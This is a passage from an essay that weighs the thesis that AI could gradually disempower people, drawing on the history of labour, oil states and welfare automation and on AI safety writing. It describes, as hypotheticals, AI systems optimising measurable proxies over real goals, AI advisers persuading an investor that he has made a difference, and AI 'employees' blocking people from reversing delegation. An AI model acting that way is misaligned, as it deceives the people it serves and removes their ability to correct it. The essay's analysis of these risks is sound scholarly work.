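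Feminists made the same objection about work in the home. In *The Power of Women and the Subversion of the Community* (1972), Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Selma James criticised Marxists for treating housewives as outside capitalist production. Somebody has to feed, clothe, comfort and raise the workers whom employers hire. An employer who pays a husband therefore benefits from two people's work, but only the husband receives a wage, which gives him authority over his wife. On this analysis, the whole economy relied on housewives, but their lack of a wage hid this.

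Silvia Federici asked why housewives could not use this position. Her pamphlet *Wages Against Housework* (1975) opens, "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." She argued that because housework was unpaid, it looked like an expression of women's nature, and housewives who complained were seen as nags rather than as workers in a labour dispute. She wanted wages for housework mainly so that women could recognise it as work and refuse to do it.

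Angela Davis disagreed in *Women, Race and Class* (1981). She pointed out that Black women in the United States had done paid housework in other people's homes for generations, and the pay had not freed them. She wanted society to take over most domestic labour and industrialise it, with jobs for women outside the home. For Davis, replacing the housewife's labour could be a liberation. That depends on the people whose work disappears being able to find other work, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to prevent.

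### The day Icelandic women stopped

On 24 October 1975, about 90% of women in Iceland stopped doing paid work, cooking, cleaning and looking after children. A radical group had proposed a strike, but the organisers called it a "day off", which more women were willing to join and which employers found harder to punish. Schools, nurseries, shops and fish-processing plants closed or ran short of staff, and many fathers had to take their children to work. Some 25,000 of the country's roughly 220,000 people gathered in Reykjavik.

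Women held three of the sixty seats in parliament at the time. Parliament passed an equality law the following year. In 1980 Icelanders elected Vigdís Finnbogadóttir, the first woman anywhere to win a national presidential election, and she later credited the day off with making her victory possible. A women's party entered parliament in 1983. The strike was probably not the only cause of these changes, since the other Nordic countries already had far more women in parliament without a strike. The equality law did not end unequal pay, and Icelandic women were still walking out over it in 2023.

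Even so, the example helps separate the effect of being needed from the effect of withdrawing work. Iceland needed its women just as much on 23 October as on 24 October, but on the 24th they stopped work together, so men and employers felt the loss all at once. They could do this because they already had the vote, lost a day's work at most, and did not risk being shot.

The South had always depended on the labour of enslaved people, but this gave them power only when they could stop working and survive. They could rarely do so together until the Civil War gave them somewhere to go. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois described what followed as a general strike. He estimated that about half a million people left the plantations, taking their labour away from the Confederacy, and many worked or fought for the Union.

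### A floor under welfare

Kulveit and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. They acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and led people into genocide. But they argue that even the worst systems relied on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this account, the reliance on people secures a minimum of human welfare but not justice, since a slaveholder who keeps his workers alive because he needs them meets that minimum.

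However, the need for labour protected labourers less than this suggests. On the sugar plantations of Jamaica and Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, deaths outnumbered births for most of the eighteenth century. Planters could replace the dead by buying new captives from Africa, so they did not need any particular labourer to survive. The system made its owners rich for generations. After Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, its planters had more reason to keep enslaved people alive and encourage births, but the enslaved population kept shrinking in most British sugar colonies.

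This history counts against the premise, because the need for human labour failed to protect the people who did it. But it supports the prediction that people are in danger when somebody powerful can replace them cheaply, and AI would be a cheap replacement for nearly everyone. In Saint-Domingue, the planters' demand for labour also left whites outnumbered by more than ten to one. The enslaved population rose in 1791, and Haiti became independent in 1804. Planters with machines in the fields would never have had to bring those people together, and armed machines might have stopped the revolt.

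### Oil, women's jobs and women's seats

Historical cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. Oil offers a more systematic test. Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing comparison to a state funded by AI is the rentier state, whose government lives largely on income from abroad, usually from oil. If people have influence because institutions need them, oil income should reduce that influence. The researchers who debate whether it does so do not discuss AI.

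Ross's *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008) applies the idea to women. When a country exports a lot of oil, its currency rises in value, which makes imports cheap and puts export factories out of business, while construction and services grow. In many poorer countries, women work in the factories but custom keeps them out of construction and shop work, so they lose jobs while men's wages rise. Oil-rich governments also hand money to households. Women whose families have a good income have less reason to take badly paid jobs, so fewer of them look for work.

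Ross then argues that paid work gives women political influence by changing how they see themselves, putting them in touch with one another, and making the economy depend on them, which forces the government to consider their interests. Only the last of these is the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The other two concern confidence and organisation, which are closer to what happened in Iceland.

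He tested this on 169 countries. From 1960 to 2002, a rise in a country's oil income tended to be followed the next year by a fall in women's share of the workforce. The link was statistically reliable but tiny, and his models explained less than 1% of the variation within countries over time. The link was much larger when he compared countries with each other over 1993 to 2002. Where oil income was one standard deviation higher, women's share of workers outside farming tended to be about a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

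Ross measured women's political influence by their share of parliamentary seats in 2002. An extra $1,280 of oil income per person, about the gap between Algeria and Libya, was associated with a drop of roughly two percentage points in that share (plausible range 0.6 to 3.4), after he accounted for the country's greater wealth. Women held 12.5% of seats in the average country, so two points is about a sixth of their representation. When Ross added women's employment to the model, the link between oil and seats shrank by about 30%. If the model is right, jobs explain a good part of the effect, but other factors explain most of it.

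Ross also compared three neighbours, all of them former French colonies with overwhelmingly Muslim populations.

| | Algeria | Morocco | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income per person, 2003 | $937 | $0 | $61 |
| Women's share of non-farm workforce | about 12% | 33.5% | no figure |
| Women's share of parliamentary seats, 2002 | 6.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

The Moroccan government promoted textile exports from 1969 to create jobs for men. Factory owners hired unmarried women instead because they could pay them less, and by 1980 women made up three-quarters of the textile workforce. The number of women's organisations rose from 5 to 32 between 1970 and 1984. In the early 1990s a coalition that included trade unions collected more than a million signatures for reform of the family laws, and the king granted a modest part of what it asked for. Further reforms followed, along with an informal 20%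 quota for women in parliament.

Tunisia fits the pattern less well, because its president gave women greater equality in marriage shortly after independence, before the textile factories opened. In South Korea, the export boom depended on women for decades before they had much say in government. By 1975, industries staffed mainly by women earned 70% of the country's export income while paying them less than half of what men earned. Women's groups founded a confrontational national federation only in 1987, when the dictatorship was giving way, and women still held just sixteen seats in the national assembly of 2000 to 2004.

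Groh and Rothschild (2012), in *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography*, dispute even the first link in Ross's chain. They re-examined his data and found no evidence that oil income causes women to leave paid work. They consider the data at least as consistent with an important role for Islam. Ross (2012), in *What's So Special about the Arabian Peninsula?*, replied that they had misdescribed his analysis and that, apart from the peninsula's extraordinary oil wealth, they had not identified anything that distinguishes it from the rest of the Middle East. His challenge is fair, but the disagreement depends heavily on a handful of neighbouring countries.

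Maurer and Potlogea (2020), in *Male-biased Demand Shocks and Women's Labour Force Participation*, found contrary evidence from large oil discoveries in the southern United States between 1900 and 1940. The discoveries raised men's wages, as Ross's model predicts, but did not drive women out of work, and more single women took jobs. Ross had allowed for something like this, since he expected oil to do no clear harm where women can work in shops and services. So even if he is right, oil reduces women's employment only where custom already bars them from other jobs. A structural critic would blame those restrictions for the harm and say that oil only exposed them.

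### Oil and democracy

The broader claim is that oil helps dictators avoid democracy. The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran, observing that a government with oil money can expand without taxing its citizens and can bribe or repress its opponents. Later scholars summarized this as "no representation without taxation".

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to challenge the claim that resource income makes countries less democratic. They argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries, so they followed each country over time. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found that more resource income accompanied less democracy in only 8. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in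 the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from about 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo compared oil states only with their own past, which misses this gap because oil states also became somewhat more democratic, though other countries moved much further.

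The size of the effect depends on the year in which Andersen and Ross put the break. If it comes in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of a hundred over five years. If it comes in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. They also admit that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. But the timing fits the theory, since oil could not free a government from relying on its taxpayers while foreign companies were keeping the money. Similarly, a government that could not tax the profits from AI would presumably still need its citizens' money.

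In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after it. Democracy scores showed no unusual trend before the peak, but fifteen years after it they had risen about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests and competitive elections became more common.

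This is the best evidence that losing an outside income makes rulers more responsive, but it does not settle why. Governments may have had to bargain with citizens because they needed their taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, or they may have run out of money to keep opponents quiet and soldiers loyal. A ruler who buys off the public still needs its acquiescence, and oil monarchies that pay their citizens well but give them little say come close to relative disempowerment.

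Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general pattern. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, and African and South-East Asian producers include both. They argue that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies last. They think a country's political institutions and the social groups that support its rulers matter more than oil.

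Iran shows why those groups matter. Smith and Waldner recall the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation of the 1979 revolution, which was that the Shah had relied on oil rather than on his subjects and so had no independent social class to defend him. His government barely needed taxpayers, but it still needed oil workers, whose strike in the autumn of 1978 cut production from about six million barrels a day to a fraction of that.

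### Neither necessary nor sufficient

People do not gain influence just because institutions depend on them. Planters depended on enslaved workers, employers on housewives, and South Korean exporters on women in factories, but for long periods none of these workers had much say. Workers gained influence when they could withhold their work together without starving or being killed, and when nobody could quickly replace them. Organisation and law also contributed to their influence.

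Being needed does not seem to be strictly necessary for influence either, at least for particular groups. Pensioners have influence after they stop working. Disabled Americans forced cities to rebuild pavements at a time when many employers would not hire them. Tunisian women gained rights from a president before exporters wanted their labour. But each of these groups lived among relatives, voters and officials whom the state did need. No country has ever been able to do without nearly its entire population, and even the oil states are far from being able to, so nobody knows whether people would keep their influence in such a country.

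Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a weaker premise than the one they sometimes seem to hold. Being useful gives people something they can withhold, though it does not give them influence. AI could take that away. Groups that have already turned their usefulness into rights would then lose the means of defending those rights, and groups that have not would lose the chance to gain them.

There is some reason to think that rights established before institutions stop needing people could outlast that need. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Norway already had strong elections, courts and unions when it found oil, and it kept them. But this is only limited reassurance, because Norway still taxes its citizens' wages and cannot run its hospitals, schools or oil platforms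 without them.

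## Why delegation continues when nobody chose the result

People have good reason not to hand all their work over to machines if being useful gives them something to withhold, but many do it anyway. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) attributes this to how people adapt to the equipment they already have. AI safety researchers focus mainly on measurement and on competition between firms and states.

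### Snowmobiles in Finnish Lapland

In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought the snowmobile to Sevettijärvi, in the far north of Finland. The Skolt Sámi there herded reindeer with skis and dogsleds, and they bought snowmobiles because the work went faster. They could now round up the animals in one sweep, so they no longer spent the winter close to the herd. Tame reindeer went wild, and the herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run. Many families sold their animals and gave up herding, and a society that once had few differences of rank soon became clearly unequal.

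Winner, who took the case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, thought the Skolts had known exactly what they were doing and yet "never knew what hit them". Nobody chose the unemployment that followed when they adopted a faster way to herd. Pelto did not think the machine alone determined the outcome, because differences between herders also affected how well they adapted.

Winner calls this kind of change drift. People adopt inventions for narrow reasons, and the effects combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He adds that the side effects are "not not intended", since hardly any plan includes steps to prevent them. People expect a new technology to have effects beyond its original purpose, and they call those effects progress. Drift also weakens the usual democratic remedy, which is for people who are losing out to organise and bargain. The Skolt families had already sold their reindeer by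 the time they could see what was at stake, and the most they could have asked for then was compensation.

Drift explains how people get into such a situation. Winner uses the idea of a "technological imperative" to explain why they stay in it. Under this imperative, anyone who chooses a means must also supply whatever it needs to work. Cars need roads, fuel and mechanics. A household that runs on electricity has to want more power stations when supply runs short, and opposing them comes to look foolish or malicious because so many lives depend on the supply. In the welfare office, the imperative would take hold once nobody on the staff remembered how to judge an application by hand, because nobody would receive benefits if the software were switched off.

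Reverse adaptation goes further, because people change what they want to suit the means they have. Winner's example is speed reading. Courses measure reading in words per minute, and their customers come to think of a book as information to take in quickly. Winner notes that Nietzsche thought readers should take a walk and ponder what they had read. Large organisations also adapt their goals in this way. After NASA landed men on the moon, it needed new reasons to keep its engineers and equipment together, so it proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies on asteroids.

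Winner denied that there is nobody at the wheel and that "the car literally drives itself". People want things and make decisions at every step, but in circumstances they have already adapted to. He preferred the word "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, to determinism, and the word allows for the possibility that people will wake up. He was describing people who fail to control technology that they could in principle control, while AI safety researchers also worry about technology that acts on its own.

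### Getting what we measure

According to Christiano, machine learning favours measurable goals because it works by trial and error on a huge scale. A campaign can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it can't quickly measure whether a message helped voters choose well, so persuasion improves faster than advice.

People would notice this and correct it for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. Christiano expects that society would eventually become too complicated for anyone to work out corrections by reasoning. People would then choose the corrections by trial and error too, and judge them by another measure. In one of his examples, an investor owns shares in ever more profitable companies and tries to spend the money on changing the world, but his advisers become very good at convincing him that he has made a difference, whether or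 not he has.

In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine that maximises a score covering only some of them. If a delivery firm's score counts speed but not safety, for example, the machine will keep giving up safety for speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which this makes the person's situation worse without limit. They also showed that the person can do better by updating the score over time. Christiano fears that people will lose the ability to do that.

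In a book published 42 years before Christiano's post, Winner described the same problem in American schools, where a measurable stand-in was displacing the real goal. Teenagers spent much of their time practising for multiple-choice college entrance tests, which did not require them to write. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers were warning that nobody would value writing unless the test included it.

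The two ideas are still different. In Christiano's argument, people keep their goals, but the institutions around them stop serving those goals. In reverse adaptation, the goals themselves change. For example, parents who want their children to write well can see that a test that ignores writing is a bad measure. If they come to believe that a good education is a high score, they no longer see a problem with the test.

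A better measure can help the first set of parents, at least for a time. The College Board added a required essay to the SAT in 2005, and Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, found that he could usually guess an essay's score from its length. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. No exam would help the second set of parents, who would need to start arguing again about what school is for.

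Reverse adaptation also needs no powerful technology, whereas Christiano's argument depends on one. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, identifies the key premise, that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. If that is wrong, AI will bring more of the problems that exams and sales targets already caused, which societies have survived. There is some reason to doubt the premise, because some goals that were hard to measure have become easier to measure. Older computers could only count the words in an essay, while current AI can judge its argument reasonably well. But a student can also use AI to write essays that get high marks from the AI grading them.

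### Competition with nobody in charge

Measurement explains what automated institutions would aim at, but not why people would keep automating after they noticed the results. Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* offers an answer, with several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, company or machine is the cause. An "agent-agnostic" process would continue even if other people or machines replaced those now involved.

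Andrew Critch's main example is the production web, a group of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from outside companies. If one company pulls out, another takes over its customers and the process continues.

A commenter on the post pointed out that a company whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. The commenter asked at what point such a company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests. Getting from efficient companies to human ruin takes a further assumption, for example that companies reinvest everything and never pay their owners, or that the owners are so few that serving them leaves most people unprotected. Structural critics would say something close to the second. Most people own little or no stock, and they could lose their livelihoods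 to a web that served its shareholders perfectly.

Critch and Stuart Russell included this kind of harm in *TASRA* (2023), their classification of large-scale risks from AI. They first divide risks by whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Where no such group exists, they call the risk "diffusion of responsibility". Winner had noticed something similar inside a single organisation, the US Department of Defense. A presidential panel that studied the department in the late 1960s often could not find out where officials had made important decisions or whom to blame for them.

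Winner and Critch disagree about competition, though. In Critch's account, companies automate because competition forces them to. Winner, drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, argued that large organisations keep going because they have escaped market pressure by buying their suppliers, setting their own prices, signing long contracts with governments and influencing the agencies that regulate them. Breaking up the largest companies would therefore weaken the organisations that worried Winner, but it could speed up a production web like Critch's by adding competitors.

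They also differ on why people could not turn back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who wanted to reverse this would have no other way to get the work done, which is Winner's imperative. But the AI systems could also stop them, because they would be doing almost everything and would not want the change reversed. Winner has no equivalent of this second obstacle. The engineers who lobbied to keep NASA's budget were citizens too, and they could not have prevented Congress from cutting it.

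### Dafoe's defence of determinism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later turned to AI governance, defended part of technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. He observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's views. He wanted it to describe claims that give more weight to technology's own momentum and its power to shape society. Such claims can be true to different degrees, and Dafoe argued that the degree depends above all on scale.

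Historians who study one factory or one machine usually find that people could have chosen differently, as David Noble did when he compared two ways of automating machine tools. Historians who compare whole continents over a century find that industrial countries ended up with rather similar factories. Dafoe attributes this similarity to military and economic competition. Countries and firms try many arrangements, and those that choose weak ones lose wars or customers, copy their rivals, or disappear. Constructivists, who stress that social groups shape technology, can therefore be right about the choices in each place while determinists are right about which choices last.

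Japan illustrates the argument. For more than two centuries its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and foreign contact, and no rival could punish them for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 25 years a new government had drafted peasants into the army, abolished the samurai's privileges and begun building railways and arsenals. Its leaders could still choose which foreign forces to copy, and they modelled the army first on France's and then on Germany's, and the navy on Britain's, but they could no longer realistically do without a modern army.

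Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same kind of explanation, so they are determinists in Dafoe's sense, though not in the sense Winner rejected. The pressure they describe is only as strong as the competition, as Tokugawa Japan also shows. With no dangerous rivals, the country developed in its own way for a very long time.

### An invented market

An example with invented figures shows how quickly competition might work. Suppose firms that delegate their decisions to AI have 10% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the other firms grow by 5%. The delegating firms at first sell one-ninth as much as the others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.10 / 1.05, or about 1.048, each year. The two groups sell the same amount when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 9 / ln(1.10 / 1.05), or about 47 years. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

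| Assumption | Years until delegating firms have half the market |
|---|---|
| They grow 10% a year, the others 5% | 47 |
| They grow 20% a year, the others 5% | 16 |
| A rule halves their advantage, so they grow 7.5% | 93 |
| After ten years, a rule removes their advantage of 10% against 5% | Never; their share stays at 15% |
| They grow 10%, and each year 5% of the remaining business switches to delegation | 9 |
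| They have no advantage, but 5% of the remaining business switches each year | 11 to 12 |

A permanent rule that removes the advantage stops the process but does not undo what has already happened. A strike that suspends the advantage for five years only delays parity by five years. The last two rows show that when other firms copy the delegating ones, the change takes about a decade whether or not delegation brings any benefit. Managers who automate because everyone else seems to be doing so can transform a market faster than competition can, and a rule that removes the advantage will not stop them unless they notice the advantage is gone.

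The advantage matters more when only some countries have the rule. Suppose half the market is in a country where everyone grows at 5%, and in the other half delegating firms grow at 10% as before. After 47 years, the cautious country's share of the combined market has fallen from 50% to 36%, although its own output has grown tenfold. Its citizens might well accept a smaller share because they haven't become poor, but its generals might not accept the loss of relative economic power.

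### What the critics say is missing

Jedlička complains that feedback in the gradual scenarios only reinforces the danger, and he names several social mechanisms that could send events in other directions. The first is interpretation, because people will react to what they think AI means for them, just as customers who believe a sound bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He expects the prospect of superhuman AI to cause upheaval before such AI exists, perhaps enough to prevent it, and calls this a "social singularity". Warnings about AI are widespread, whereas Winner's Skolts had nobody to warn them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses one such warning, a twelve-minute video from October 2025 in which the US senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI could wipe out the working class.

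Interpretation can also speed up adoption, as the invented market shows, and so can organised conflict, another of Jedlička's mechanisms. He imagines "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or independence, and "AI-loyalists" who defend the industry their income depends on. People who grow attached to AI companions might join the loyalists.

Lock-in helps his case even less. He cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width and shaped the network from then on. Such episodes show that politics can direct a technology early. They also show that the choice is very hard to reverse later, which is what Kulveit and colleagues say about disempowerment.

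His point about differences between countries is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be global and permanent, but Jedlička thinks AI is more likely to spread at different speeds under different institutions. He suggests that the European Union's welfare states may soften the shock of lost jobs, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control may also let it limit the harm. The Chinese example is an odd choice, because a party that can restrain AI companies without consulting its citizens may protect their jobs but does not protect their influence.

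Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. Christiano's post also describes more resistance than the charge of passivity suggests. He expects popular movements for reform, which he thinks would be badly directed, and some states that slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily. So their disagreement is about whether resistance would work.

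### Where resistance has worked

The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812. Their first attacks, in Nottinghamshire, were on stocking frames, a type of machine already two centuries old. The stockingers objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods at low pay. Jedlička presents the Luddites as rebels against the power loom, which is true of Lancashire. In Winner's account, they asked whether a machine improved the product and the work, and they broke machines partly because they had no lawful union. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 it hanged seventeen men at York. Britain had about 2,400 power looms that year and about 250,000 in 1850.

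The Swing Riots ended differently. From 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England smashed the threshing machines that took away their winter work. Courts hanged nineteen of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines did not come back on the old scale, and that the labourers had been the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Labour in those counties was so cheap that a threshing machine saved a farmer little, so he gave it up without much pressure.

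Supersonic passenger flight followed a similar course. Winner quotes an enthusiast who thought it obvious that supersonic airliners would come, and then "Super SST's". Campaigners objected to the noise, the cost and the possible damage to the atmosphere, and Congress stopped paying for the American version in 1971. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. The campaign succeeded partly because supersonic airliners were expensive to run.

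In both cases people gave up a machine that offered only a small advantage, so neither is much of a guide to AI that does most work better and more cheaply. But other groups have won concessions by being hard to replace. Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, though writers may choose to use it with the company's consent. In 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days, and their new contract kept the existing ban on fully automated terminals. Ports elsewhere have automated far more, but foreign ports cannot easily take the business because goods for New York still have to land near New York.

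These strikes are the negative feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios lack. They worked because studios still needed writers and ports still needed dockers, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Protests that don't withhold labor have achieved less so far. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to poison their training data, and he admits that current protests are not large enough to stop AI from spreading.

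Governments can act without withholding labour, but they face the competition that Dafoe described. The European Union passed a broad law on AI in 2024. In November 2025, before most of the rules on high-risk uses had taken effect, the European Commission proposed postponing them. It cited unfinished technical standards and presented the wider package as a way to make European companies more competitive. A defender of the safety account could cite this as strong evidence that countries face pressure when they try to slow AI down, although the proposal would delay the rules rather than repeal them.

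A structural critic can answer that people also make the rules of competition. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, and that a shorter day would therefore ruin them. Ten years later Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and the cotton industry went on growing. The law applied to every British mill at once, so none could gain an advantage over the others by working women and teenagers longer. Britain then dominated the world's cotton trade, so its mills faced little threat from foreign competitors. A similar rule for AI would need to cover the main competitors, including at least the United States and China.

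Critics can also object that warnings about gradual disempowerment could help to bring it about. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, and extended the worry that determinism is undemocratic to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley idea that inventors should not need permission to try things. The critics' argument would be that if managers and voters believe handing decisions to AI is inevitable, they will stop asking whether it helps, and firms will copy one another as they do in the last row of the table.

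Safety researchers can reply that they publish such warnings to change the outcome, and that fashions that disappoint people tend to fade. That reply holds only while people can still go back. A firm that regrets automating after a year can rehire the people it dismissed. After thirty years, most of them will have retired, and nobody will have trained their successors.

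## What people lose when decisions are handed to a system

A firm that dismisses its experts loses their skill. When an office hands its decisions to a system, its staff may also lose the authority to make exceptions, and the people it serves may lose any way of getting mistakes corrected. These losses can occur separately. For example, a clerk may still know how to judge an application but have no power to do so, and an applicant can keep a legal right of appeal without being able to find out what went wrong.

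### Officials who can bend the rules

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the classic account of officials' discretion, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. The rules are too many and too vague to settle every case, and there is never enough time or money, so these officials decide whom to help first and which missing document to overlook, and claimants experience those decisions as the policy.

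Lipsky also described practices he did not admire. Overworked officials ration their help by making people wait, and they favour clients who seem likely to succeed. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studies automated public services, recalls in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* that until the 1960s white caseworkers used rules about "suitable" homes to keep Black families off welfare. Claimants cannot go elsewhere for welfare, so a hostile caseworker can dominate them as thoroughly as any software. Whether the public suffers when officials lose discretion depends on what replaces it.

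### Indiana's welfare offices

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels of Indiana, who called the state's welfare system wasteful and prone to fraud, awarded IBM a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars to modernise it. Until then each family had a caseworker who met them in person and helped them through the whole application. From October 2007, people in a growing number of counties applied online or by phone instead. A computer queued each task for the next free worker, so applicants spoke to someone different every time they called.

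The system involved no AI in today's sense, and the state still made the final decision on each case. But workers could no longer act on their own initiative to help people prove they were eligible. They often treated a missing page or a missed call as a "failure to cooperate", and the notices they sent did not specify the mistake. Documents piled up unprocessed or went missing, about 11,000 of them by December 2007 and nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Call centre staff sometimes recommended refusing an application early because this made their processing times look better. The problem Christiano worries about, in which measurable substitutes replace real goals, can evidently arise without machine learning.

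Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because she was in hospital with cancer. She lost her benefits, and with them her medication and free transport to medical appointments. Eubanks told NPR (2018) that Young died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. Another applicant, Dionna McGairk, was deaf and needed a relay service for her telephone interview, but the call centre staff did not understand the service and told her to get help. "I can answer my questions myself," she said through an interpreter at a public meeting in Muncie.

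Eubanks reports that by 2009 more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, and that denials had risen 54% compared with the previous three years. Her publisher, Macmillan, counts a million applications rather than residents in its description of her book, *Automating Inequality*. That is more plausible in a state of about 6.4 million people, since the same person could be denied several times. None of these figures isolates the effect of automation, because a recession was pushing more people to apply, and more applications lead to more denials.

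Indiana stopped expanding IBM's system in January 2009, when it had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares those counties with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. Enrolment in the two groups had followed the same trend for years beforehand. A year after automation, enrolment was down 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. The recession cannot easily explain these falls because it affected both groups. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences between programmes largely to how often people had to prove their eligibility again. Families on cash assistance did so every six months and also had to report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year.

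Among people already receiving benefits, those who dropped out tended to be poorer, less educated and more often disabled. Among new applicants, the system mostly put off people who needed help less. A defender of the scheme could welcome the effect on applicants, because a welfare office may want to discourage people who can manage without it, but the effect on existing recipients is hard to defend. In December 2009 Indiana cancelled the contract and moved decisions back to local offices, but four years later Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

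IBM and the state then went to court over the contract, and according to Indiana Courts (2019), the state's Supreme Court upheld a $125 million award to Indiana for IBM's breach. Applicants had to bring their own case, and in 2012 the same court held that the denial notices explained so little that they violated due process. The state had abandoned the system more than two years before that ruling.

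### When the appeal works and the scheme continues

Indiana could blame a contractor for bad work, but in the Netherlands the software did roughly what officials wanted. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff were not told why a score was high. The authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, and many debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. By an early official estimate, it wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019. Many were single parents, had low incomes or came from immigrant families.

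The model explains only part of this. It influenced which families officials investigated, but the harsh recoveries began years before the model was in use. Parents could appeal, and many did, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law left the authority no room to reduce a repayment. Software played no part in the judges' decision to give up their own discretion.

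SyRI, another Dutch system, linked government records on work, benefits, housing and other matters to select people for fraud investigations, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it. The court found that the law breached the right to private life because outsiders could not adequately check how SyRI produced its risk reports. The organisations that sued did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

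An Australian scheme shows how little a successful appeal can change. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, traces it to a government elected in 2013 that wanted to recover overpaid benefits cheaply through data matching, automation and outside debt collectors. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight. People with irregular work could appear to owe money and then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not challenge his rulings, so they applied only to the people who had appealed, and it kept raising debts the same way. It conceded only in 2019, during a test case in the Federal Court, and later refunded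 about A$750 million to some 381,000 people.

### Typesetters and typists

Losses of skill are harder to assess, partly because people disagree about what counts as skill. Cynthia Cockburn's *Brothers* (1983), the best-known feminist study of the problem, examines newspaper compositors in London. They had set type in hot metal on Linotype machines, whose ninety-key keyboards had their own layout. They served long apprenticeships, and their union had kept women out of the trade. When newspapers brought in computerised typesetting, with keyboards laid out like a typewriter's, the men Cockburn interviewed felt that their craft had turned into typing, which they regarded as women's work.

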